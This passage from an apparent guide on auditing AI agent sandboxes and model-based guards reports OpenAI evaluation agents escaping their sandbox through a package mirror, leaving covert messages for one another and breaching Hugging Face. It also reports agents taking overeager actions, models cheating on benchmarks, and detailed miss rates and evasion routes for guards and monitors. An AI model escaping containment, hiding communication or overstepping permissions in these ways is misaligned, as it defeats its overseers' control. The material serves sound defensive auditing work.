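In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) stated in an update that month that the environment gave the agents no direct internet access. But some of the work required software packages, which OpenAI supplied through an internal mirror running Artifactory, a commercial product. The mirror fetched packages from the internet so that the agents' containers did not have to.

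OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes what went wrong. The agents could reach the mirror and the mirror could reach the internet, so a flaw in the mirror could give the agents internet access. From 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw. One agent had already gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked its connection, and it reached the internet only by exploiting the mirror. Between 11 and 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

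The mirror had given trouble for two months. In May, agents began to leave notes for one another on it. They needed no flaw for this, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials that allowed writing. By late May some had used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, and in late June others gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the mirror offline on 5 July. Over two days it blocked the vulnerable paths, removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted what agents could request. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later through a separate flaw. (For May and June there is only OpenAI's account, since the outside investigators had a remit of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).)

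The weakness was in the design, which let agents reach a complex service with internet access, so an auditor who checked the repairs of 5 and 6 July might well have found them all correct. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that environment and now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code, with a second layer of network controls outside the sandbox. It also bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet through another service ("transitive" access), except for a cached service for specific tasks.

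An auditor should trace network access one step beyond the allowlist. For each service the sandbox can reach, the builder should know what that service can reach and what would happen if an attacker controlled it. Two sandboxes that can write to the same service are not isolated from each other, even if each is otherwise secure.

### Containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines

All these limits depend on the software that separates the sandbox from the host machine. Much of the risk in that separation involves the kernel, the core of the operating system, which gives programs access to files and hardware.

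A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. All containers on a host share its kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose them all. A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, is an ordinary program that intercepts the sandbox's system calls and handles most of them itself, which slows the sandbox somewhat. A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the hardware. *Tracekit Box* uses the Firecracker monitor, which starts a virtual machine in a few tenths of a second, fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine.

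In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five sandbox products on six measures in May 2026, using one Linux server and default settings. They assumed an operator who runs hostile code on their own machine. Each product relies on an engine to isolate the code. Some of the measures describe the engine, and others describe how the product uses it.

| Measure | Arrakis (microVM, Cloud Hypervisor) | E2B, self-hosted (microVM, Firecracker) | Microsandbox (microVM, libkrun) | gVisor (user-space kernel) | Daytona (container, runc) |
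|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack surface: risky features within reach, of 14 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Leakage: facts about the host exposed, of 28 probes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Hardening: protective layers that the operator cannot add without changing the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Published engine flaws in 24 months (actual or potential escapes) | 2 (1) | 2 (2) | 0 | 3 (0) | 4 (4) |
| Patching: engine version that the product installs | Unchanged for 471 days | Unchanged for 399 days | Updated every 1–3 months | Current | Current |
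| Public fuzzing of the engine | Tests exist, but the project only compiles them | None | None | Continuous | Narrow |

The first row counts kernel features, devices and files that past attacks have used. Reaching one does not mean an attack would succeed. Fuzzing, in the last row, means feeding a program large amounts of generated input to find crashes.

The type of isolation explains some of the differences in the table. Daytona, the container product, leaked the most information about its host, and all four published flaws in its engine were escapes. But the claim in the study's abstract that the types separate cleanly on every architectural measure is too strong, because in the first row the container ties with one microVM and does slightly better than another.

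Andronchik and Lokhmakov argue that no single measure is enough for a comparison, and Firecracker is their clearest example. Its filter is the tightest in the set, allowing only 55 system calls. Both flaws published in it during the period could still let an attacker affect the host, although neither came with a demonstrated full takeover. A buyer who looked only at attack surface would probably consider Firecracker the safest microVM, but would not learn how many mistakes remain in the code an attacker can reach.

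Counts of published flaws can mislead as well. Libkrun, the engine in Microsandbox, has none, but it also has no public fuzzing, and the researchers found no academic study of it. The zero may only mean that nobody has looked, and the researchers left libkrun out of their ranking by published flaws. Evidence of fuzzing can also mislead. Cloud Hypervisor had a fuzzing test for the component in which a serious flaw appeared in 2026, but its automated checks compiled the test without running it. Someone outside the core team found the flaw in a manual audit.

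An audit should examine both patching and hardening, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other. Daytona receives fixes promptly, but it starts its containers in a privileged mode that rules out four of the protective layers an operator might want to add. Arrakis permits every layer, but it stayed on the same version of its engine, Cloud Hypervisor, through 12 releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. Engine developers generally had a fix ready on the day they announced a flaw. Most of the delay came from the products that use the engines, so an auditor should ask who updates the engine and when they last did so.

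Andronchik and Lokhmakov ask four separate questions about each product: how well it resists escape, how much it reveals about the host, whether the operator can harden it, and whether fixes arrive. They give no overall score. Only gVisor passed on escape without reservations, and no product did so on all four questions.

The researchers also report two corrections to their own work that apply to any audit. Checking only the main thread of Arrakis's engine would have suggested that it had no system-call filter, but 32 of its 33 threads had one. An earlier version of the study rated Daytona's engine as unpatched because the researchers had assumed an installation method other than the one in Daytona's documentation. An auditor should test the product as its users install it.

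The study is limited to versions from May 2026. The researchers tried no live attacks, and they inferred from source code, without testing, that some of the protective layers would work. The study doesn't cover customers who share a server. It also leaves network egress and the handling of secrets to later work, so none of its six measures would have caught the approved-domain flaw in Cowork.

It also does not include the built-in sandboxes of desktop operating systems, such as Seatbelt on macOS, which Claude Code uses. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, as a container does, but the kernel enforces Seatbelt's policy. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for Macs, says that comparing Seatbelt with a microVM depends on the threat model and would need its own study. A well-configured Seatbelt policy may be enough against an agent that makes mistakes. A microVM becomes more attractive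 if the auditor has to assume that an attacker can exploit an unknown kernel flaw.

### Tools outside the sandbox, and exceptions

In the first version of Cowork, the entire agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at startup made the application unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop out and left only code execution inside. The company says this had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code. That seems reasonable for code, but an auditor should list what the loop can do directly on the host if it follows an injected instruction.

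Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. These are small programs that give an agent extra tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Inside the virtual machine they were harder to audit and broke when it updated, and some needed access to programs on the host anyway. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow. A buyer who hears that Cowork runs in a virtual machine could easily assume that the virtual machine confines these tools too. The auditor should record every component that runs outside the virtual machine, its rights, and which requests it accepts from inside.

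Users sometimes have a good reason to let an agent do more than the sandbox allows, and the mechanism that grants these exceptions is another boundary to examine. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the limits for each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead this process to run a command without the limits. The first version of Cowork had no component that could grant exceptions, which made it safer but less flexible.

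Whether users should be able to approve exceptions to the sandbox depends partly on who they are. A developer can often judge a shell command, but where the typical user cannot, Anthropic recommends a fixed boundary set by an administrator. The auditor checks that an exception covers exactly what the user approved, that it ends when it should, and that the agent cannot grant itself one. The auditor also prevents the sandbox from starting, to confirm that the system fails closed, blocking commands rather than running them without the sandbox.

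### Which parts need the most review

The approved-domain case is the main evidence for Anthropic's advice to be wary of custom components, because its own proxy failed while gVisor and the other standard parts held up. Anthropic had already applied this principle before launching code execution in its chat product, by focusing its review on the newer parts it had built around gVisor.

This is one company's experience, and other evidence from 2026 complicates it. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor are standard components, and both had potential escapes that year. The mirror that failed at OpenAI was another company's commercial product. However, OpenAI was relying on it to keep determined attackers off the internet, an unusual job for a package server. Whether a component has withstood attacks in its current role may matter more than who wrote it.

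Suppose the maintainers of the invented guard added a sandbox that combines a standard operating-system feature with a 500-line egress proxy written by the coding agent. The auditor would check the standard feature's version, settings and update process, which might take an afternoon. The proxy would need a full reading and several days of tests, though it is far smaller. Outsiders can do this kind of review when the code is public, as it is for Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic published.

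### The cost to monitoring

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on staff computers to watch for signs of an attack. Corporate security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software could not monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that confines the agent also keeps the monitoring out, so the software detects only one opaque process. Anthropic currently lets administrators export event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

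A stronger sandbox can therefore give a customer less warning when something goes wrong. The auditor can measure this by performing a few harmless but conspicuous actions inside the sandbox and checking which ones the customer's security team can see, and how soon. As with a tool guard, the logs belong where the agent cannot alter them, in this case outside the virtual machine.

Monitoring helps only if someone acts on what it detects. On 27 June, eleven days before the agents' escape in July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity. The responders traced it to the cyber evaluation and recognised that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI is now building tools that let responders quickly halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task.

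## How should a guard that is itself a model be tested?

An auditor can read the code of a rule-based guard and work out what it will do with a given command. If a trained model makes the decisions, the auditor can still read the code around it, but the decisions depend on the model's learned weights and its English instructions. Nobody can tell from reading these whether the model will block a particular deletion, so the auditor has to measure how often it is wrong.

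The best-documented example of a model used as a guard is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which parts are fixed in code. Read-only tools and file edits inside the project skip the classifier, while shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere go to it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tool results, which might contain injected text. A separate detector scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

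An auditor can check all of this, including what happens when the model doesn't answer, with the methods that suit any tool guard. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents a guard that combines fixed rules with an optional model, and includes 13 tests to confirm that a failure triggers a request for review and never silent approval.

### Missed and wrongly blocked actions

A model-based guard can miss harmful actions or block harmless ones. The two error rates should be considered together, since a guard that blocked everything would miss no harmful actions. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reviews only the actions the first flagged, and reasons before it decides. Anthropic measured the first stage alone and then both stages together.

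| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. An auditor should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, both measured on the configuration that customers run. In May 2026 Anthropic was still reporting the two-stage result, which was that the two stages together caught about 83% of overeager actions.

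The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. Anthropic also took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no harmful actions that everybody overlooked.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits. An auditor's test set for such a guard therefore needs many cases in which the user approved something similar to the harmful action but not the action itself.

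### How the test set changes the result

Other tests of auto mode gave very different miss rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which auto mode missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands, while the 1,053 paid testers who judged the same prompts missed far more. Anthropic does not say how many different commands the study used, which matters more for judging the classifier than the number of testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response to Apollo's first results, it missed 7% of these attacks.

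According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich found that Auto Mode failed to stop 81% of risky changes in their test. They wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests around four routine jobs, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Many of the risky changes were file edits inside the project, which never reach Auto Mode's classifier, so the 81% probably reflects gaps in coverage as well as bad judgement by the classifier.

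A miss rate depends on both the guard and the collection of harmful actions it is tested on, so these results don't contradict one another. A buyer should look for the collection that most resembles what their own agents do. For a team that gives vague instructions to an agent with access to production servers, the 128 ambiguous requests may be a closer match than the synthetic attacks.

Data from real use avoids artificial cases but is hard to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

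### What zero failures can prove

Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 runs succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose that each attack succeeds with probability p. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

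(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When n is large, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. If all 720 runs count as independent tests, the bound is about 0.4%. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, it is about 4.1%.

Which of the two to use depends on the claim. Ten runs of one scenario use the same task and the same attack, and differ only through the model's randomness. If an attack has failed nine times, the tenth run adds little information about any other attack. The 0.4% bound is defensible for the narrow claim that repeating these 72 scenarios on the same software would give an average success rate below 0.4%, even if some scenarios are much harder to resist than others.

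But a real attacker will write a new scenario. For new scenarios of the same kind, the scenario is the independent unit, and the test supports only the weaker claim that fewer than 4.1% of them would produce even one success in ten runs. This bound assumes that the 72 scenarios are a random sample. If they were variations on a dozen basic attacks, n would be nearer 12 and the bound about 22%. An auditor should ask how the testers produced the scenarios before calculating a bound.

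Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. It did not adapt them to the newer models or to auto mode, so neither bound applies to an attacker who adapts them.

The test also provides little evidence of how well the classifier works. Anthropic reports that with auto mode off, the attacks succeeded against its latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 runs, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence of a guard's effect. The same scenarios succeeded in 19.03% of runs against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and in 5.83% with Codex's own model-based guard on, a reduction of about 70%.

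To measure a guard separately from the agent, an auditor needs harmful actions to reach it. If the agent rarely attempts any, the auditor can feed recorded or invented tool calls directly to the guard, much as Apollo did with its altered sessions.

### Attackers who keep trying

A single-attempt success rate understates the risk, because a real attacker can plant instructions in hundreds of places. If the guard is public, the attacker can also test attacks on a private copy until one works, and then needs only one attempt against the victim.

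If attempts were independent, an attack with success rate p would succeed at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table compares this probability with measured rates for four Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.7 figures from Anthropic's May 2026 account, and the rest from the Opus 5 system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

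| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Same number, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | about 10% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are lower than the calculated ones, probably because attempts always fail in some scenarios and succeed easily in others. They are still many times the single-attempt rates. An auditor therefore has to measure repeated attempts directly, because their success rate can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone.

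The fall from 5–6% to 2.0% isn't a like-for-like improvement. The number of attempts differed, and the news site TechFeed reports that Anthropic had replaced the older benchmark because its models had nearly reached the best possible score. The new benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, so its fifteen attempts are probably fifteen stored attacks that don't change in response to the model's replies. But Anthropic described the 100 attempts against Opus 4.7 as adaptive.

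People who adjust their attacks after each reply keep finding ones that work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. They had some advantages over real attackers, since they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, but they could not continue an attack over several turns.

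A few skilled participants seem to have disproportionately affected the competition's results, so a buyer should ask who tested a guard and for how long. The testers should see the guard's decision after each attempt, and they should report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have defeated defences previously reported to have a 0% attack success rate.

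Builders will want to use successful attacks to improve the guard, but those attacks then no longer provide a fair test. In a two-week pilot, Apollo therefore gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld a second set for retesting. Anthropic used the first set to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on the withheld attacks. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

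Yang's *AgentTrust* gave the right verdict on 96.7% of 630 scenarios, but Yang had patched its rules before that run and so does not present the scenarios as unseen. On a separate set of 300 scenarios, adding four rules that matched made-up web domains in the test raised accuracy from 95.0% to 97.0%. Yang reports 95.0% as the main result.

### When the user supplies the attack

In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, an employee unknowingly gave Claude Code a researcher's malicious prompt, and the agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. Better scores on prompt injection would not have helped, because the instruction came from the user. This exposes a gap in guards such as auto mode's classifier, which checks whether the user authorised an action. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. All 25 runs used one prompt, so the result is almost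 no guide to how often such tricks work in general.

A builder can add rules that apply whatever the user asks for. By August, Anthropic had added a category of "hard denies" to auto mode, covering actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to outside parties. But the classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs in the category, and the first version missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks. Limits on file access and outgoing traffic do not depend on this recognition, so they hold however reasonable the instruction sounds.

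Anthropic staff shared the prompt that had worked on the company's internal Slack, which some internal agents read, so the test material became a possible attack. The team added a marker string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. Auditors who collect successful attacks should store them where no agent can read them, and clients should ask where they are stored.

### What fixed rules cannot judge

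Limits on the environment cannot replace a model-based guard everywhere, because the same action may be fine in one situation and harmful in another. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative rights. Auto mode stopped both actions. A team that needs public code-sharing and sometimes creates administrators cannot forbid these actions, and a sandbox that permits them will also do so when they are harmful.

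Anthropic found that the context matters. When its engineers gave the classifier only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed fewer harmful actions than any other version they tried, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested. A fixed rule that judges only the command has the same problem.

The safest way to combine fixed rules with a model is probably to let the model make decisions stricter but never looser. In Yang's design, fixed rules come first, the model judges only the cases they leave unclear, and the stricter verdict applies. A mistake by the model can then let through an unclear case, but not an action that a rule forbids. Claude Code also applies a user's permission rules before its classifier, except that auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let almost any command skip the classifier. An auditor can confirm this order by reading the code.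 For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

### What to retest after a change

Small changes can alter the error rates substantially. The two stages of auto mode's classifier receive the same prompt except for the final instruction, where the first is told to lean towards blocking and the second to reason carefully. As the earlier table shows, this difference raises the miss rate for overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. Any change to the wording, the blocking threshold or the information the classifier receives therefore calls for measuring both kinds of error again.

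A new model in either the guard or the agent also calls for a new test. A different agent will attempt different harmful actions and respond differently to injected text. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives success rates for attacks on browser agents without safeguards. Letting the model reason at length before acting raised the rate from 17.8% to 31.5% against Opus 4.8 but lowered it from 4.30% to 3.70% against Opus 5, so the effect on the first model did not predict the effect on the second.

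Published results can go out of date within weeks. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were current on 17 July 2026, and by the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of its guard. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) proposes repeating such tests when a new version of a guard ships or the models it supervises become riskier.

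Suppose the maintainers of the invented guard added a model to judge commands that none of the user's rules match. They could keep every past test case and run the old and new versions side by side after each change. They should list newly missed actions separately from newly caught ones, because a better average can hide a new weakness, as the 2% in Apollo's retest shows. To claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, they would need 299 independent harmful cases with no misses. If they then adjusted the prompt to fix something they noticed in those cases, they would need 299 new cases to make the same claim about the new version.

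## How does AI-written code change what a review must do?

The checks described so far apply to any guard, whoever wrote it. But a coding agent wrote most of the invented guard, and nobody has read all of the code. An auditor therefore needs some idea of how many flaws to expect, and has to work without some of the usual evidence, such as an author's explanation of why a line is there.

### Flaw rates in small tasks

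Most published figures come from companies that sell security products or services and therefore have an interest in alarming results. Veracode, which sells a code scanner, has repeated one test since 2025. The test has 80 tasks in four programming languages, and in each one a model has to complete code from a comment describing a function. Every task has secure and insecure solutions, and the instructions don't mention security. Veracode then uses its own scanner to check the completed code for known flaws.

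Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) found that models completed 55% of tasks securely. The newest models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put the figure at 56% in July. In October, Veracode (2026) reported 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing the top score of 73%.

| Tasks completed securely | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
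|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (outside text alters a database query) | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| Cross-site scripting (outside text runs as code in a web page) | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection (outside text forges log entries) | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Overall | 55% | 56% | 62% |

The rise to 62% is hard to interpret. Each type of flaw has the same number of tasks, so the overall rate should equal the average of the four rates above it. But that average is about 50% in every column, so the two sets of figures presumably cover different groups of models. Veracode attributes most of the gain to cross-site scripting, but a three-point gain on a quarter of the tasks would add less than one point overall. The set of models tested also changed, from 11 in July to 18 in October. The best score did rise, from 68% to 73%.

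Log injection matters most for a tool guard, because the guard's log contains commands that the agent wrote, possibly under a stranger's influence. Models avoided log injection in about one task in eight. An auditor can check that a command containing line breaks still appears as a single log entry. The usual fix is to encode line breaks before writing the command to the log.

Flood (2026) ran a broader test in May for the security consultancy IOActive, described in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*. He gave 27 models and coding tools 730 ordinary programming requests in 27 languages, and scored the results with automated detectors. Of the 19,710 samples, 52.6% were fully secure and 31.6% were fully vulnerable. Of the container configurations, which many sandboxes depend on, 70.2% were vulnerable.

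Some rankings look odd. StarCoder2, a small open model, scored higher than GPT-5.4, perhaps because the detectors favour short, simple code. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% on its own but 78.7% inside OpenAI's Codex app, so a rate for a raw model may not apply to an agent built on it. Flood also repeated some requests five times at a high randomness setting. In 13.8% of those tests, the same model got full marks in one run and zero in another. An auditor who finds one careful path check therefore can't assume the agent wrote the next one as carefully.

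Automated scoring adds its own errors. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared the output of two popular scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, with trained reviewers' labels for 1,080 samples written by GPT-4o. The reviewers judged 61% of the samples secure. Semgrep rated 60% secure, but the totals were close because its false alarms and missed vulnerabilities cancelled out, and its results matched the reviewers' labels on only 65% of individual samples. CodeQL found only about a third of the vulnerable samples. The study didn't test Veracode's scanner or IOActive's detectors, but it is a good reason to distrust a clean scan of any particular file.

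### Tests in real projects

SusVibes, an academic benchmark from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the work of a coding agent. It has 186 tasks from 100 software projects. In each task, an agent has to build a feature where the project's developers once had to fix a security flaw. Hidden tests from that fix then show whether the agent's version has the same flaw. Among the older agents tested, 79.3% of the working solutions were insecure.

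Endor Labs, a software security company, reproduced the study's results and now runs the benchmark on new models. It tells the agents to follow security best practices but doesn't tell them that a flaw is involved. In September 2026, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code produced working code in 87.2% of tasks and code that was also secure in 37.4%. For GPT-6 Astra in Codex, the figures were 82.1% and 34.1%. About 42% of the working patches from either model were secure, up from roughly 30% for their predecessors. A patch that passes all of a project's ordinary tests is therefore still more likely than not to contain the flaw.

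These scores need some care because the original fixes are public, and a model may remember one from its training data. A recheck that removed such cases and corrected other scoring errors cut the secure share for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from 23.5% to 14.5% (Compagna, 2026, *Recall, not reasoning*). *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports 17 confirmed cases of cheating for Fable 5.1 in the September tests and none for Astra.

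Every task in the benchmark comes from a place where human developers had already made a mistake, so the scores also can't show how often agents make mistakes in ordinary code, or whether they make them more often than people do.

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026), a study funded by another security vendor, Checkmarx, found a similar gap. Four recent models solved 83–95% of 200 tasks, but only 24–36% of the answers were both correct and free of the flaw each task targeted. Having the model write a threat model first and review the code's security afterwards raised this to 47–56%, at four to five times the computing cost. In several cases, a model named the right defence in its planning notes but left it out of the code. A reviewer should therefore not take a comment such as "path validated above" as evidence that the validation exists.

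### From a function to a whole guard

Secure Code Warrior, which sells security training and rule sets for coding agents, had more than 30 models build over 15,000 applications and measured between 0.24 and 3.66 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. At those rates, the invented guard's 6,000 lines would contain roughly one to 22 vulnerabilities. The company also cites a Stanford figure of about 0.08 per 1,000 lines for code committed by people alone, which would mean about half a vulnerability in the whole guard. It acknowledges that the methods differ, so the comparison is unreliable.

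Even the wide range may be wrong for a guard, because whole applications contain different flaws from single functions. The worst flaws in a tool guard, such as settings that load before the trust prompt, mostly arise between functions, so they can't appear in a test that asks for only one function. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) tested raw models, with no agent tools or human review. The maintainers of the invented guard may have asked for security and corrected some early mistakes, so these rates may be too pessimistic.

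The small tasks do provide good evidence that you can tell little about code's security from whether it works. The invented guard's passing tests are mostly evidence that it works, not that it is secure.

### When a model keeps revising its own code

An agent that builds a guard over many steps repeatedly changes the same functions. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tested how repeated revision affects code that starts out secure. They took ten samples in C and Java, including a file handler and a permission check, and confirmed with scanners and expert review that none had known vulnerabilities. GPT-4o then revised each sample ten times under each of four kinds of instruction: make it faster, add features, make it more secure, or simply improve it. Each round started from the previous round's output, without human intervention. The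 researchers checked the resulting 400 versions with scanners and by hand.

Versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three. According to the abstract, critical vulnerabilities rose 37.6% after five rounds. Since the starting code had none, the increase must be measured from an early round, but the paper doesn't show the calculation.

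Requests for features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities over the whole experiment, while requests for security led to 38. But even when asked for better security, the model made the code more secure in only 27% of rounds, mostly the first three. Later rounds often added layers of encryption or validation that didn't fit together properly.

The experiment was small, used a model that is now old, and had no comparison group of human programmers making the same changes. Some of the increase probably came simply from the code growing, since new features create new places for mistakes whoever writes them, and vulnerabilities increased with the complexity of the code. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to a 2026 agent, which would usually run tests between rounds.

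In one sample, a model asked to make the code faster removed a bounds check in the first round. In another, a vague request for improvement led the model to simplify a database query and drop the protection against injection. Both changes did roughly what the instruction asked for. An auditor of the invented guard can look for such changes by comparing the first version of each security function with the current one, especially for deleted lines. Shukla and colleagues recommend that a developer review the code after at most three rounds by a model alone, though three is a rule of thumb from this one experiment.

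### Reviewing code without an author

When a reviewer finds a strange condition in hand-written code, the author can usually say what it is for. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes how reviewers without such an author have to reconstruct what a change was meant to do before they can judge whether it is safe. SRLabs sells audits, so it benefits from this argument, but the problem is easy to see in the invented guard. If the code lets a command through when the user's rules file is empty, neither maintainer may know whether anybody intended that. An agent will give a reason if asked, but it may be making one up after the fact.

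SRLabs advises writing down the intended invariants, meaning conditions that must always hold, for any change that affects authorisation or policy. For a guard, the most useful form is a short list of things that must never happen:

- A tool call runs without a decision from the guard.
- A call that matches a deny rule runs because it also matches an allow rule.
- The agent changes the rules that apply to it.
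- A call runs because part of the check crashed or timed out.

The maintainers should write this list themselves. A list the agent derived from the code would describe what the code does, including its mistakes. For each entry, the auditor finds the lines that prevent the event and then looks for a way around them. This works better than reading the files in order, because a missing check leaves no suspicious line to notice. If the maintainers can't agree on an entry, their disagreement is worth reporting.

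Security can also depend on the order of lines that each look correct. Haynes describes a flaw in the compiler for Vyper, a programming language, in which the program recorded an array's new length before copying the data. A bounds check could then pass when it should have failed. The fix was to copy the data first. The compiler still passes every functional test in the project with the two lines in the wrong order.

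Agents also tend to make large changes. A request to support one more shell might produce a thousand changed lines that mix new behaviour with renamed variables and moved files. The maintainers can require each change to have one purpose, with renaming done separately. SRLabs also wants a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool's output, which is hard for a thousand lines at once. Smaller changes in future don't help an outside auditor who receives the finished guard, but the auditor can ask for any saved prompts behind past changes, which at least record what a person wanted.

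Duplicated logic is hard to notice because each copy looks fine on its own. An agent working on one file may write a new function to resolve links in a path, unaware that another file already has one. When someone later fixes a flaw in the first function, the second still has it. The auditor should search for every place that resolves a path, parses a command or decides whether to allow a call. The fix is to keep one function for each job and have all other code call it.

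Agents also add software packages that a project doesn't need, and sometimes name packages that don't exist. An invented name usually causes a harmless error, but a stranger can register that name and publish anything under it. For each package in the guard, the auditor should find out what it is for, who publishes it, and whether a few lines of the guard's own code could replace it. The builder should then pin the remaining packages by recording the exact version and a cryptographic hash of each, so that installation fails if the contents differ. The auditor's check has to come first because pinning a bad package keeps it in the guard.

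The tests have a similar weakness if the same agent wrote them. If the agent wrongly believed that a specific allow rule should override a general deny rule, it would write code that does this and a test confirming it, and the test would pass. Someone who hasn't seen the code should therefore write a separate set of tests from the list of things that must never happen. SRLabs asks for at least one negative test with each sensitive change. For a guard, that means a test that attempts something forbidden and checks that the guard refuses it.

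### Breaking the guard on purpose

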